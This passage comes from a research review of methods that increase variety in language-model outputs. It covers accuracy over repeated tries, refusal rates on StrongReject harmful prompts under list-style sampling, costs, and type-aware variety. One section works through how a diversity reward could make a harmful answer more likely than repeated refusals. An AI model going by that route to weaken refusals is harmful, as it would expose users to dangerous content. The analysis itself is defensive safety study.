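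These figures show that the failures are mostly occasional slips on questions that the models can answer. If each of four tries had an independent 97% chance of being right, all four would be right 89% of the time. If the models had instead failed the same 3% of families every time, both the score for four tries and the score for at least one success would have stayed at 97%. The strict score covers both repeated tries and changes of wording, so it doesn't show how much of the failure comes from random sampling alone. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also reports significant progress here over the preceding six months.

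Kelly and colleagues compared finished models, not one model before and after diversity training. But the sharpening exponent gives a rough idea of what such training could do. Take a question that a model gets right 97% of the time, with one wrong answer making up the rest:

| Exponent γ | Right on one try | Right on all four tries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (sharper) | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 1 (unchanged) | 97% | 89% |
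| 0.5 (flatter) | 85% | 52% |

Sharpening makes a model repeat its most likely output, which reduces variety in tasks like joke writing but helps on questions where the most likely answer is right. An objective that flattened the distribution over all outputs would undo both effects. Direct Diversity Optimization avoids this by flattening the distribution only among actions that a program has verified as successful.

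### Refusals

A dangerous request resembles a question with one right answer, because the model should refuse it every time. Zhang and colleagues sent 353 harmful prompts from the StrongReject benchmark to six models and had the benchmark's AI judge assess the replies.

| Prompt | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Direct request | 98.22% |
| "Tell another", one answer per turn | 98.60% |
| Plain list | 97.20% |
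| Verbalized Sampling | 97.45% |
| VS-CoT | 97.81% |
| VS-Multi | 97.91% |

With Verbalized Sampling, models failed to refuse about 9 of the 353 prompts on average, compared with about 6 for direct requests. This small difference could be due to chance. Asking for a plain list of answers without probabilities did slightly worse than Verbalized Sampling, so if there is an effect, asking for several answers is a more likely cause than asking for probabilities.

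The published rates don't show how often a list contained at least one harmful answer, which matters more if a user sees the whole list. If each answer had an independent 1.8% chance of being harmful, about 9% of lists of five would contain one. The real figure is probably lower, since failures tend to cluster on particular prompts. The test also didn't combine list prompts with techniques for getting round refusals.

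Changing the prompt leaves the model's training intact, so this result is only weak evidence about diversity training. By the same arithmetic as before, flattening with an exponent of 0.5 would lower a refusal rate of 98.2% to 88%. A reward for variety could also weaken refusals. Suppose a model gives eight answers to a dangerous request. Seven are refusals with the same meaning and a quality score of 8, and one is a harmful answer with a score of 2. Under DARLING's rule, each refusal differs from only one of the seven other answers, so its score is multiplied by 1/7, giving a reward of 1.14. The harmful answer differs from all seven and keeps its full score of 2, so training would make it more likely. Setting a quality gate above 2 or leaving such prompts out of the diversity reward would prevent this.

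Ismayilzada and colleagues noticed unsafe answers after training for creativity, which is some evidence that more variety can reduce safety, though their training data may partly explain those answers. Researchers could test this directly by sampling many answers to each harmful prompt before and after diversity training, then comparing how many prompts get at least one harmful answer.

### Computing cost and delay

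Zhang and colleagues compare their prompts using the same number of answers from each. Thirty jokes take six calls with lists of five or thirty calls with direct requests, so the amount of generated text is similar. But for someone who wants one answer, the model has to generate about five times as much text to produce a list of five. The user also waits longer, because software can't draw from the list until the model has finished it. At 60 tokens per second, a 300-token story takes 5 seconds and a list of five takes 25. For one-line jokes the difference hardly matters, and an application with many users could save the four unused jokes for other people.

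When someone asks for another answer in the same conversation, the model has to process everything it has already written. Over thirty answers, this adds up to processing 435 earlier answers, counting repeats, though software can store much of that work between turns. The model also has to write these answers one after another, whereas separate requests can run at the same time.

Training moves the computing cost to the developer. ReDiPO draws 32 answers to each of about 5,500 prompts, or roughly 176,000 answers, before training starts. DARLING compares every pair of answers within a group, so a group of eight requires 28 comparisons, and 1,000 steps with 32 prompts each require nearly 900,000. A small classifier can make these comparisons cheaply. Jain and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge in one version, which is much more expensive. After training, a plain request costs no more than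 before unless the model has learned to write longer answers.

### Limiting variety to the prompts that need it

Tailored lists already work this way through the prompt. When asked for five different responses to questions with one right answer, GPT-4o gave 1.94 different answers on average, but with the tailored instruction it gave exactly one. Its answers were still often wrong. Accuracy on SimpleQA was 28% with the tailored list and 36% with separate requests, a difference that could be chance with only 50 questions.

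The method depends on the model recognising the type of request. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o chose the same type as the researchers for 82% to 86% of prompts, compared with 56% for Llama 3.1 8B and 46% for Mistral 7B. Treating a request for advice as an open problem does little harm, but treating a factual question as creative writing can lead the model to make up facts. Claude averaged 1.08 different answers on questions with one answer, which suggests that it seldom made the second mistake.

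Training a model to make this distinction has proved harder. Jain and colleagues rewarded sameness on questions with one right answer and variety elsewhere (last row of the Llama table). Variety in stories and advice rose sharply, but the model still gave 3.89 different answers to factual questions, far above the 1.45 before training. More than half of the training prompts were creative writing, which may have left too few factual ones to learn from. With a more balanced set and a temperature of 0.1, the count was 1.87, compared with 3.15 after ordinary GRPO and 1.08 before training. MoDA offers a simpler way to control variety, because an application can leave out its role numbers.

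The evidence behind such a choice is uneven. Many experiments have measured the loss of quality, though mostly with AI judges. For Verbalized Sampling, factual accuracy and refusals have each been checked in only one modest test. The argument that diversity training weakens refusals rests mainly on arithmetic and one team's observation about unsafe answers. A cautious developer would still keep such training away from harmful prompts, but none of the eight types covers requests that a model should refuse. A dangerous request phrased as a story would count as creative writing, so the system would need to check for danger before setting the amount of variety.
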